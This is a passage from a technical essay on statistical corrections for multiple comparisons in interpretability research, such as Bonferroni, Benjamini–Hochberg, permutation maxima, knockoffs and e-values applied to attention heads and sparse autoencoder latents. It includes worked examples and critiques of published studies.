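Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This makes a linear result more informative, but it relies on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly. A linear map could miss a variable stored in some other way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, a problem that also arises with probes.

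The nonlinear maps had low accuracy when the training and test prompts shared no names, which exposes some of the overfitting. A random split of the prompts would not have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in both sets.

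## Correcting for a search over many components

Testing GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives if none of the heads mattered. A search over the latents of an SAE can produce far more. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studies an SAE with 32,768 latents, about 1,640 of which would pass at the same level by chance if none of them mattered.

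The problem remains when some of the effects are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, imagines an experiment that uses about 10,000 SAE latents to compare what two groups of people wrote, where the treatment affects 100 of the latents. If testing each latent at the 5% level detects all 100, it will also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of the roughly 595 discoveries will be false.

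### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni threshold is α/m, where α is the chosen family-wise error rate and m is the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If m₀ of the components have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which cannot exceed α. This is true even if the components are correlated, as long as each p-value is valid.

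For 32,768 latents, the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.0000015. Meeting this threshold requires a moderate increase in data. With a normally distributed test statistic, an average effect must lie about 2.0 standard errors from zero to pass a single test, 3.6 to pass among 144 and 4.8 among 32,768. To have an even chance of detecting the same effect, a researcher needs about 3.3 times as many prompts for 144 heads as for one, and about six times as many for 32,768 latents.

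Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee, also under any correlation, and never makes fewer discoveries:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and accept only the components before it.

The thresholds can rise while keeping the chance of any false positive at or below α, because all m₀ components with no effect remain to be tested when the procedure reaches the first of them, so the threshold at that point is at most α/m₀. The gain is small when few components have an effect. After ten discoveries among 144 heads, the threshold has risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00037.

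### Benjamini–Hochberg on ten p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with kq/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept the components at ranks 1 to k, including any that missed their own thresholds.

The table applies several corrections at the 5% level to ten invented p-values. The last column shows the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg for correlated tests.

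| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
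| 8 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.460 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Discoveries | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The fifth p-value, 0.027, is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.025. It still passes because the sixth, 0.029, is below 0.030.

The thresholds come from estimating the share of false positives. If none of the ten components mattered, a cut-off of 0.029 would let through 10 × 0.029 = 0.29 of them on average. Six components pass, so the estimated share of false positives is 0.29/6, or 4.8%. Including the seventh would require a cut-off of 0.048 and raise the estimate to 6.9%.

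The 5% limit applies to the share of discoveries that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, with the share counted as zero when there are no discoveries. Any particular list can therefore contain more than 5% false discoveries. When no component has an effect, the share is 100% in every experiment that reports a discovery, so keeping the average to 5% means that at most one experiment in 20 reports any. In that case, controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise error rate.

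### A map of candidates or a single claim

Benjamini–Hochberg works well for listing candidates for further testing, but its guarantee covers the whole list, not a selection from it. Suppose a search at a 10% false discovery rate produces 100 latents, and a paper focuses on the one that seems to represent deception. Around ten of the 100 may be false, and that one could easily be among them. A main claim about a single component needs family-wise control or a new test of that component on fresh prompts. The component's measured effect also needs re-estimating, because effects that survive a search tend to be overestimated.

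Strong results in a family can also make it easier for weaker ones to pass. If 95 of 1,000 latents have p-values close to zero, the threshold at rank 96 is 96 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.0048. If the researcher had tested the other 905 latents separately, the threshold for the lowest p-value among them would have been 0.05/905, or about 0.000055.

As a compromise between the two standards, Carlson recommends controlling the probability of k or more false discoveries. With k = 10 and a 5% level, the researcher can be 95% confident that the list contains fewer than ten false positives. A related method limits the probability that the share of false discoveries exceeds a chosen proportion. Either statement helps a reader judge a single list more than an average over hypothetical repetitions does.

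### Correlated heads and competing latents

Attention heads process the same text and feed into one another, so their measured effects are correlated. Sparse autoencoder latents are correlated too. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. They estimated how well activations along other latents' directions predicted the network's activation along each selected latent's direction. For 96–99% of the selected directions, activations along the other directions explained more than 90% of the variance.

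When tests are correlated, false positives occur in clusters, as they did in the brain scan of a dead salmon. Because the false discovery rate is an average across experiments, a rate of 5% could mean that nine experiments in ten contain no false discoveries and half the discoveries in the tenth are false.

It may also invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, whose standard proof covers tests that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Roughly, as the p-value of a component with no effect rises, the other p-values must tend to rise or stay the same. One-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed effects meet this condition, but two-sided tests may not.

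TopK SAEs give a further reason to doubt that the condition holds. They allow only a fixed number of latents to be active on each token, so each active latent leaves one fewer place for the others. If the SAE chose its active latents uniformly at random, this competition would be negligible, with a correlation of about −0.00003 between any two of 32,768 latents. In practice, it is likely to be strongest between latents with similar directions, because once one is active, adding the other does little to improve the reconstruction. The condition may well fail for such pairs, but this would not necessarily raise the false discovery rate much.

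The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure removes the doubt at a price. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

and then holds the false discovery rate at q under any dependence. The divisor is about 5.6 for 144 tests and 11 for 32,768. Without it, the false discovery rate of Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level could in the worst case reach about 28% for 144 heads and 55% for 32,768 latents. Those worst cases require contrived patterns of dependence, and guarding against them is expensive. In the table of ten p-values, Benjamini–Yekutieli makes one discovery, fewer than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni offers a stronger guarantee under equally weak assumptions. It overtakes Bonferroni only when there are enough discoveries to offset the divisor.

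Researchers disagree about whether the risk matters for latents. Guo and colleagues used ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, whereas Carlson argues that the dependence between latents is too complicated for methods that assume independence or a known form of dependence. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, avoids the problem by using e-values.

Another solution is to let the data show how strongly the tests are correlated. The maximum-statistic method does this by repeating the entire search on data with no real effect. For the ablation experiment with 100 prompts, extended to all 144 heads, it works as follows:

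1. For each head, divide the average drop in performance by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that prompt's drops for all 144 heads together.
3. Recalculate the 144 statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Give each head the adjusted p-value (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of repetitions whose largest statistic is at least as large as that head's.

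A head passes at the 5% level if its adjusted p-value is at most 0.05, with no further correction. This controls the family-wise error rate if the drops for heads with no effect are symmetric around zero. Dividing by the standard error keeps the noisiest head from setting the threshold for all the others. For a search that correlates latents with labels, the researcher shuffles the labels in step 2, using the same shuffle for every latent.

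Treating all the heads together in step 2 preserves their correlations. If the 144 heads were 12 groups of 12 identical copies, the method would in effect correct for 12 tests, and a head would need an unadjusted p-value of about 0.004 instead of the 0.00035 that Bonferroni requires. The method requires no extra runs of the network because it reuses the drops already measured.

### Why 100 random networks are not enough

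Sign flips and shuffled labels are cheap, but random networks are not, and this causes trouble when a researcher tests latents one by one. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If k latents reach that minimum, Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level accepts them only if

1/101 ≤ 0.05 × k / 32,768

which requires k to be at least 6,489. If 6,000 latents reached the minimum and the rest behaved as expected by chance, the procedure would report nothing. Benjamini–Yekutieli would report nothing even if all 32,768 latents reached it.

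The strictness of the procedure is justified. If no latent mattered, about one in 101, or 324 latents, would still outscore all their random copies. There must be at least 6,489 discoveries for those 324 to make up no more than 5% of them.

The table shows how many null copies are necessary before any discovery is possible at the 5% level.

| Components in the family | Copies needed for one discovery | Copies needed if ten components share the smallest p-value (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
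|---|---|---|
| 20 | 399 | 39 |
| 144 | 2,879 | 287 |
| 512 | 10,239 | 1,023 |
| 32,768 | 655,359 | 65,535 |

At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed, training 655,359 of them on one GPU would take almost 900 years.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) faced a small version of this problem in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, when they tested which visual concepts influence an image classifier. They note that the number of permutations per layer has to rise in proportion to the number of layers tested. The worst-case running time therefore rises with the square of the number of layers, and they tested only five.

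A more basic problem with giving each latent its own random-network p-value is that a latent has no counterpart in a random network. Suppose latent 17 in the trained network's SAE responds to legal language. A new SAE trained on a random network also has a latent 17, but the number is just a position in a list, and that latent might respond to the word "Stark", so comparing the two is meaningless. Reusing the original SAE on the random network doesn't help, because its directions were fitted to activations that the random network does not produce. Attention heads have a fixed layer, but their order within it is equally arbitrary before training. Random networks can therefore show what scores to expect from latents in general, but not from any individual latent.

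The researcher can use this by pooling the scores of all latents from all 100 random networks into one reference set of about 3.3 million, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0000003. She can also skip the p-values and compare counts. If 400 latents in the trained network score above some threshold and the random networks average 20, the estimated false discovery rate at that threshold is 20/400, or 5%. If she used auto-interpretability scores, the estimate for the largest Pythia model would probably be close to 100%, since Heap and colleagues found similar scores in trained and random networks.

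A pooled null treats all latents alike, but a latent active on one token in a million has much noisier scores than one active on one token in ten. The researcher should at least compare latents from the same layer with similar activation frequencies. Also, 3.3 million scores from 100 networks are not equivalent to 3.3 million independent draws. If the number of latents above the threshold ranged from 2 to 150 across the random networks, an average of 20 would be a poor estimate of the number of false positives in a single trained network.

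Researchers can avoid matching latents across networks by recording the highest score in each random network and using those maxima to compute an adjusted p-value for every latent in the trained network. Nineteen random networks are enough to reach an adjusted p-value of 0.05, however many latents each SAE has. But a latent must outperform the best latent in nearly every random network, so many genuine latents with unremarkable scores will fail. The method also assumes that latents unrelated to the claim score no higher in the trained network than they would in a random one.

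A smaller family chosen in advance also requires fewer copies. With 100 copies, a single latent can pass only if the family has no more than five members. Enkhbayar reduced 32,768 latents to the 512 with the highest average activation before testing their relation to sentiment (using knockoffs, another way to control the false discovery rate). This choice did not use the sentiment labels, so it did not favour latents that happened to match them, but it may have discarded rare latents that matter.

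Méloux and colleagues point out that shuffled labels are among the nulls that need the least compute, since the researcher can reuse stored activations. She could therefore use many thousands of shuffles to find latents that predict sentiment better than chance, and a few dozen random networks to test whether the number of such latents, or the best score, depends on training. The second test wouldn't show that training produced any particular latent on the list, but even 100 random networks could rarely show that.

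### What counts as the family

The family of tests is every test that could have produced the reported claim, including tests the researcher ran but did not report. There are often many more tests in the family than components in the final figure.

For instance, a researcher might patch 144 heads at 15 token positions, measure the effect with two metrics and try three kinds of ablation, which makes 12,960 tests. If she reports only the most striking combination and corrects for 144 heads, her significance threshold is about 0.00035. If there are no real effects, she should expect 12,960 × 0.05/144 = 4.5 false positives across the search.

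The same applies to layers, prompt templates and SAEs. A researcher who trains SAEs on six layers and presents the layer with the clearest result has searched all six. Rewording prompts until a head stands out is also a search, even if nobody counted the versions.

Carlson suggests preregistering the choice of SAE and argues that trying many SAEs to get a desired result is unlikely to work, because similar latents often appear in different SAEs. But the choice can still determine which features a researcher is able to find. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, one type of SAE recovered several times as many true features as the others.

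When software makes all the choices, the maximum-statistic method can correct for them together. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher reruns every layer, metric and SAE on the shuffled data and keeps the highest score from the whole search. Unlike Bonferroni, this accounts for the overlap between analyses. It can't correct for choices she based on the results. For those, she needs to fix the claim and test it once on new prompts, which leaves only one test in the family.

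Splitting one search into several families weakens the guarantee. Guo and colleagues ran Benjamini–Hochberg separately for each of eleven tasks, which suits claims about individual tasks but does not guarantee a 5% false discovery rate for the combined list. Suppose one task yields a single real latent and the other ten have none to find. Each of those ten has up to a 5% chance of producing a false discovery. If the tasks are independent and each task with a false discovery adds one false latent, the expected share of false discoveries in the combined list is about 22%.

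Méloux and colleagues exempt from correction exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher can rank all 32,768 latents and look at the top 50 without calculating a p-value, as long as she presents them as leads.

### What published searches have done

One branch of the field has used corrections for a fairly long time. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which tests whether a concept such as "striped" influences an image classifier's decisions. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images, which gives a direction for "striped". The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra output.

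Even a meaningless set of images gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images. They then used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for two tests. They described this as controlling the false discovery rate. It does so for two tests, because the false discovery rate never exceeds the family-wise error rate, but their experiments covered many concepts, classes and layers, so the family contained more than two tests.

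A larger correction would not have been enough. Pfau and colleagues applied TCAV to pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as colour and aprons or texture and great white sharks. Every concept was significant under the t-test, before and after correction. They traced this to the test, which underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary.

Repeating the training makes false positives more likely. If 500 runs for a meaningless concept average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.0045 and the average lies 6.7 standard errors from 0.5. The difference would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests. But all 500 runs use the same concept images, so they show only that the score is stable for those images. A different meaningless set might average 0.46.

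Pfau and colleagues instead shuffled the concept labels of the images, learned new directions and compared their scores with the real direction's score. The false-positive rate fell to 5% for colour and 13% for texture before a Bonferroni correction, and to zero after it. The evidence is thin because these percentages could come from one false positive in 20 tests and two in 15. Their p-value formula also leaves out the extra 1 used in the Monte Carlo formula, so it can give a p-value of zero.

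*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used TCAV to study how networks recognise skin cancer. It compared 20 scores for each concept with 20 scores from random image sets, which are a better reference than 0.5. It then applied Benjamini–Hochberg within a stated family of seven concepts. The t-test assumes independent runs, but the null runs were not independent because they all shared one fixed random set. The study covered three networks, two layers in each and three ways of choosing concept images. If it tested every combination, there were 18 families of seven. With no real effects and independent families, the chance of at least one false discovery could be as high as 60%.

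Some recent work with SAEs keeps the family of tests small by splitting the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for features of texts that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. They trained a TopK SAE with around a thousand latents on numerical representations of the texts, then used a regression to choose the 20 latents that together best predicted the outcome. One language model described each latent, and another marked which texts in a held-out set matched the descriptions. The team tested for significance only after this step, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

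Across three datasets, 45 of the 60 descriptions passed, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. If each p-value is valid, 60 tests at that threshold should give no more than 0.15 false positives on average. The result concerns texts, but the same design would work for a claim about the inner workings of a language model. Researchers would search on one set of prompts, write down a short list and test it on another set.

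Carlson prefers to test all the latents. Choosing only those that best predict an outcome narrows the search but gives the researcher another decision to adjust. It may discard latents that the treatment affects if they explain little of the variation. Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each stage. That mattered little to Movva and colleagues, who held out between 4,400 and 12,000 examples per dataset, but Carlson's method is meant for experiments with a few hundred participants.

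Guo and colleagues searched only 329 to 679 latents per model, which they selected by how often they were active, without using the outcome. Benjamini–Hochberg at the 5% level then produced 481 pairs of latent and task in the larger Gemma model but only 24 in Llama. They computed p-values from a normal approximation, which avoids the lower limit that permutations impose. However, the approximation has to be accurate far into the tail, because a lone discovery among 679 latents must lie about 3.8 standard errors above zero.

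It is unclear how often researchers skip the correction. Enkhbayar writes that they often report correlations without accounting for multiple comparisons, but gives no examples and no count like the one Bennett and colleagues made for brain imaging.

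## Knockoffs and e-values for selecting autoencoder latents

Benjamini–Hochberg needs a valid p-value for every latent, and its guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence between latents. Knockoffs avoid p-values by comparing each latent with an artificial copy of itself. E-values are another measure of evidence. Researchers can safely combine them however they are correlated, and can update them while the experiment is still running.

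### A decoy for every latent

Suppose a researcher wants to know which latents are related to whether a film review is favourable. If she correlates each latent with the label separately, a latent for "subtitles" might pass only because reviews of subtitled films in her sample often contain the word "masterpiece". *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) presents Model-X knockoffs, which use a stricter criterion. A variable is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other variables are known.

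The method has five steps:

1. Build a decoy, or knockoff, for each latent from the activations alone, without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so the decoys need the same correlations as the originals.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the latents and all the decoys together, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
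3. For each latent, calculate W = |coefficient of the latent| − |coefficient of its decoy|.
4. Choose a threshold τ, using the number of contests that the decoys won.
5. Select every latent with W of at least τ.

A null latent has no advantage over its decoy. Candès and colleagues prove that, whatever the sizes of the W values, their signs for null latents behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. About as many null latents should therefore have W above a threshold t as below −t. The researcher can't see which latents are null, but she can count all the latents below −t. That count estimates the number of false positives above t and, if anything, is too high. The version called knockoff+ sets τ to the smallest t for which

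(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate.

For example, suppose a researcher sets q to 0.2 and ranks the contests from largest to smallest absolute value of W. Real latents win the first seven, a decoy wins the eighth, and real latents win the next three. After seven contests the ratio is 1/7, which is below q. The decoy's win raises it to 2/7, but after 11 contests it falls to 2/10, which equals q, so the researcher can select the ten real latents.

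Because of the 1 in the numerator, knockoff+ selects either nothing or at least 1/q latents, where q is the target false discovery rate. The smallest possible nonempty selection is 10 latents at a 10% target and 20 at 5%.

### 129 latents for film reviews

Enkhbayar applied knockoff+ to an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The regression's 1,024 inputs were the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents and a decoy for each. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed.

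At most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower, compared with the 129 selected. With 11, the formula gives (1 + 11)/129, or 9.3%. With 12 it would give 10.1%, which is above the 10% limit. If the decoys were sound, many of the selected latents do carry information about sentiment.

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But as with Benjamini–Hochberg, the guarantee covers only the average over repeated experiments, so a single list can exceed 10%. For example, suppose a researcher decides beforehand to go down the ranking until the twelfth decoy win, and the 12 latents that lost to their decoys are all null. On average, 12 other null latents will have beaten their decoys by then. But about 4% of the time, 22 or more will have done so, which is at least 17% of a list of 129.

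The decoys are random too, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed. Another draw would give a somewhat different list.

### Gaussian decoys for sparse latents

The knockoff method requires knowing the distribution of the latents, but not how the label depends on them. Enkhbayar treated this distribution as Gaussian, which produces knockoffs with the right means and covariances. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the abstract, but elsewhere claims a guarantee that doesn't assume normality.

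Sparse latents are far from Gaussian. The latent with the third-highest W was exactly zero on 95% of inputs, while a Gaussian decoy is practically never zero. Anyone looking at the two columns could tell which was real, so the swap condition fails, and the proof that the signs of W for null latents behave like fair coin flips no longer applies.

This can produce false positives. Suppose latent A switches on whenever latent B passes a certain value, and reviews become much more likely to be favourable at that same value. A adds no information once B is known, so A is null. But the regression can only fit a straight line to B, so A improves the fit by supplying the step. A's Gaussian decoy copies only the correlations, so it reproduces the step less well, and A will beat it more than half the time.

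Candès and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from simulations that knockoffs tolerate some error in the distribution. How much error they tolerate with SAE latents is unknown. The researcher could find out by inventing labels that depend on, say, 50 latents of her choice, so that she knows which latents should be selected. She would then run the whole procedure on those labels and count how many of the selected latents are not among the 50.

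She could also build better decoys. *Panning for Gold* lists plentiful unlabelled data among the conditions that suit the method, and she can run a language model on as much unlabelled text as she likes. *Auto-Encoding Knockoff Generator for FDR Controlled Variable Selection* (2018) proposes a generator intended for any type of data, which would avoid the Gaussian assumption.

### The 383 latents that missed the threshold

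Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But knockoff+ limits only false positives, so a latent it doesn't select may still carry information about sentiment.

Judging by the published figures, the selection may have missed some informative latents. W was positive for 332 of the 512 latents and zero or negative for the other 180. Null latents should split about evenly, so the surplus of 152 positive values has to come from latents that carry information. About 118 of these are probably on the list of 129, if it contains about 11 false positives. That leaves about 34 among the other 383 latents. This rough estimate has a standard error of about 19 and assumes that the decoys were valid.

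Enkhbayar's way of building decoys also makes relevant latents easy to miss. It uses the same constant s for every latent, and each latent's covariance with its own decoy is its variance minus s. The covariances are consistent only if s is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix. If all latents have a variance of 1 and even one pair has a correlation of 0.99, s can't exceed 0.02. Every latent in the analysis then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its decoy, which makes them hard to distinguish in the regression. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many variables.

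If two latents are exact copies, each is redundant given the other, so both are null by definition, however well they predict sentiment. Near-copies aren't strictly null, but they are hard to detect as relevant. Guo and colleagues note that an SAE can spread one concept across several statistically dependent latents. The same difficulty can arise in that case.

Other latents matter only in combination. Candès and colleagues give the example of two binary variables and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two variables together determine the label, although neither is related to it alone. Enkhbayar's regression adds up the contributions of separate latents, so it would miss a pair of latents like this.

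The gap between selected and rejected latents, which Enkhbayar also cites as evidence of a genuine signal, could come from noise, because any list of numbers shows a gap when it is sorted and split at a threshold. The selected latents' average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their typical standard deviation, was 1.79. With pure Gaussian noise, the top quarter's average would be about twice the average size of the rest, and Cohen's d would be about 2.7. The 1.79 is therefore no evidence of a signal. The ratio of 5.4 is higher than Gaussian noise would give, but noise with a long upper tail would also give a higher ratio.

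Similarly, the paper interprets strongly negative W values (the lowest was −0.445) as signs of misleading latents. But null latents should score below their decoys about half the time, so a few strongly negative values among hundreds of latents need no special explanation.

Even a correctly selected latent has passed a fairly narrow test. Enkhbayar compared it with only the 511 other latents in the analysis and left out 32,256, so it may be a proxy for a rarer latent that was not active enough to be included. A latent for "dreadful" in an SAE trained on a random network could also pass. Knockoffs test association with the label, which does not show that the network uses the latent.

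### Testing by betting

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. An e-value is easiest to understand as the result of a series of bets, which Glenn Shafer calls "imaginary betting" in *E-values* (ERCIM News, 2026).

A researcher wants to test whether ablating a latent harms GPT-2 small's performance on the Mary-and-John prompts. Her null hypothesis is that ablation lowers the model's preference for the right name on at most half of all such prompts. She starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each new prompt, bets half her money at even odds that the preference will fall. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if she wins and by 0.5 if she loses. Under the null hypothesis, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so her expected wealth never exceeds one dollar.

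Her wealth at any point is an e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, she could plan to quit at $20 and finish, on average, with more than the dollar she started with, which is impossible when no bet is in her favour. Because of this result, known as Ville's inequality, she can check her wealth after every prompt and stop when she likes. She could not do this with ordinary p-values. If she tested at 0.05 after each of ten equal batches and stopped at the first significant result, her false-positive rate would be about 19%.

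The betting method has somewhat less power than a test with a fixed sample size. Suppose the preference appears on 23 of 30 prompts. A researcher who had fixed the number of prompts at 30 would get a one-sided p-value of 0.0026, or about 1 in 380. The bettor would have 1.5²³ × 0.5⁷, or about $88.

The size of the stake also matters. If ablation lowers the preference on 60% of prompts, the null hypothesis is false, but a bettor who starts with $1 and stakes half her money on each prompt will have about 71 cents after ten typical prompts. If she stakes a fifth instead, she will have $1.22 after those ten prompts and will need about 150 prompts to reach $20.

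Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses betting for patching and ablation scores between 0 and 1, and adjusts the stake after every result. The wealth after n prompts is

(1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

where B is the score on each prompt, m is the average score under the null hypothesis, and λ sets the stake. With scores of 1 and 0, m = 0.5 and λ = 1, this is the half-stake bet above. The researcher must choose each λ before seeing the score it applies to.

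### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values. Their procedure, e-BH, has three steps for m latents and a target rate α:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα).
3. Accept the k latents with the largest e-values.

The proof that this controls the false discovery rate is short. Suppose the procedure accepts k latents. Each null latent among them adds 1/k to the share of false discoveries. To be accepted, a latent needs an e-value e of at least m/(kα), which means that 1/k is at most αe/m. Adding these up gives

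share of false discoveries ≤ (α/m) × (sum of the e-values of all null latents)

Each null latent's e-value has an expected value of at most 1. If m₀ latents are null, the expected share is therefore at most αm₀/m, which can't exceed α. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are correlated, so the bound holds however the latents depend on each other.

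The same argument fails for p-values because 1/p would have to replace the e-value, and the expected value of 1/p is infinite under the null hypothesis when p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A researcher who already has p-values can convert them to e-values, for instance with e = 1/√p − 1, but the conversion usually loses too much power to be worthwhile. A p-value of 0.0034 becomes an e-value of only about 16. Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH on converted p-values will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg. They recommend e-values mainly where the experiment produces them naturally, as in betting, or where a valid p-value is hard to construct.

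E-BH can also reduce the randomness of knockoffs. According to *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025), every method that controls the false discovery rate is equivalent to e-BH with suitable "compound" e-values. The expected values of compound e-values only have to add up to at most m across all the null latents, which is a looser condition than for ordinary e-values. For knockoff+, each selected latent has a compound e-value of m/(1 + N), where N is the number of latents at or below −τ, and every other latent has a value of zero. If N was 11 in Enkhbayar's experiment, each selected latent has an e-value of 512/12, or 42.7, just above the 39.7 that e-BH requires for 129 discoveries at 10%.

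A researcher can therefore draw fresh decoys many times, average each latent's e-values over the runs and apply e-BH to the averages. Each run should use a stricter false discovery rate target than the final step. With targets of 5% for each run and 10% for the final step, a latent selected in about half the runs can still pass, provided the runs select similar numbers of latents. Averaging doesn't correct for decoys built on a wrong assumption about the distribution.

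### Stopping when there are many latents

A researcher testing one latent can stop betting whenever she likes. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with doing this for many latents. She may decide when to stop by looking at all of them, and the results for one can reveal the upcoming results for another.

Suppose she tests latents A and B on the same 500 prompts but in a different order. She may already know from testing A that the next few prompts in B's order are unusual ones on which ablation hardly matters. If she stops testing B before those prompts, she avoids bets she expected to lose, and B's wealth is no longer a valid e-value.

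She can prevent this by drawing each prompt independently and testing every latent on it before moving on to the next. The effects on a given prompt may still be correlated across latents, but past results then give her no information about the next prompt. This satisfies Wang and colleagues' condition that new results depend on earlier ones only through information the researcher already has when she places her bets. With such a shared record, she can even stop testing some latents earlier than others. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) states the same limit of αm₀/m for that case.

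She has to use each latent's wealth at the time she stops, not the highest value it reached, because the expected value of that maximum can be greater than 1. Any unpromising latents she drops along the way still count towards m.

### Six latents for the Mary-and-John prompts

Khera combined betting with ablation in a study for a July 2026 ICML workshop on hypothesis testing. For each candidate latent, Khera compared GPT-2 small's performance with and without the latent and turned the paired results into an e-value, which grows as evidence accumulates. Khera then applied e-BH across the candidates. On the Mary-and-John task, six of 89 latents passed at a target false discovery rate of 5%.

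The e-value that a latent needs depends on how many others pass with it:

| Discoveries among 89 candidates | Smallest e-value needed at 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 3 | 593 |
| 6 | 297 |
| 7 | 254 |
| 20 | 89 |

The sixth-largest e-value must therefore have been at least 297 and the seventh below 254. In the example with half stakes, a latent whose ablation lowers the preference on 80% of prompts would typically need about 31 prompts to reach 297. One that does so on 60% of prompts would need about 280, even with the better stake of one fifth. Latents with weak effects can easily be missing from the list because the experiment used too few prompts.

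Five of the six latents had published interpretations that matched the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but how strongly it supports the selection depends on how many of the other 83 candidates had equally suitable interpretations. Khera also tested the procedure on artificial data with known answers and found no false discoveries in ten runs, which suggests the procedure is cautious, given its 5% target. Khera reports that it recovered latents in proportion to the size of their effects.

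If the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, she can use p-values and ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) took this approach when ablating latents that respond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. For six discoveries among 89, Benjamini–Hochberg requires p-values of at most 0.0034. A latent that passes 23 of 30 prompts would meet that threshold, but its e-value of 88 would be well below the 297 needed for e-values. However, she can no longer stop early, and she may lose the false discovery rate guarantee if the tests are correlated.

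Khera also ran Gaussian knockoffs on the same data, and they selected nothing. The abstract doesn't give the target rate or the version of the method for that run. If it was knockoff+ at 5%, the result is almost uninformative, because at that rate the method selects either at least 20 latents or none. If only six latents mattered and all six easily beat their decoys, knockoff+ would almost certainly select nothing, even with perfect decoys. To reach 20 without a single decoy win, the next 14 latents in the ranking, all null, would also have to beat their decoys, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

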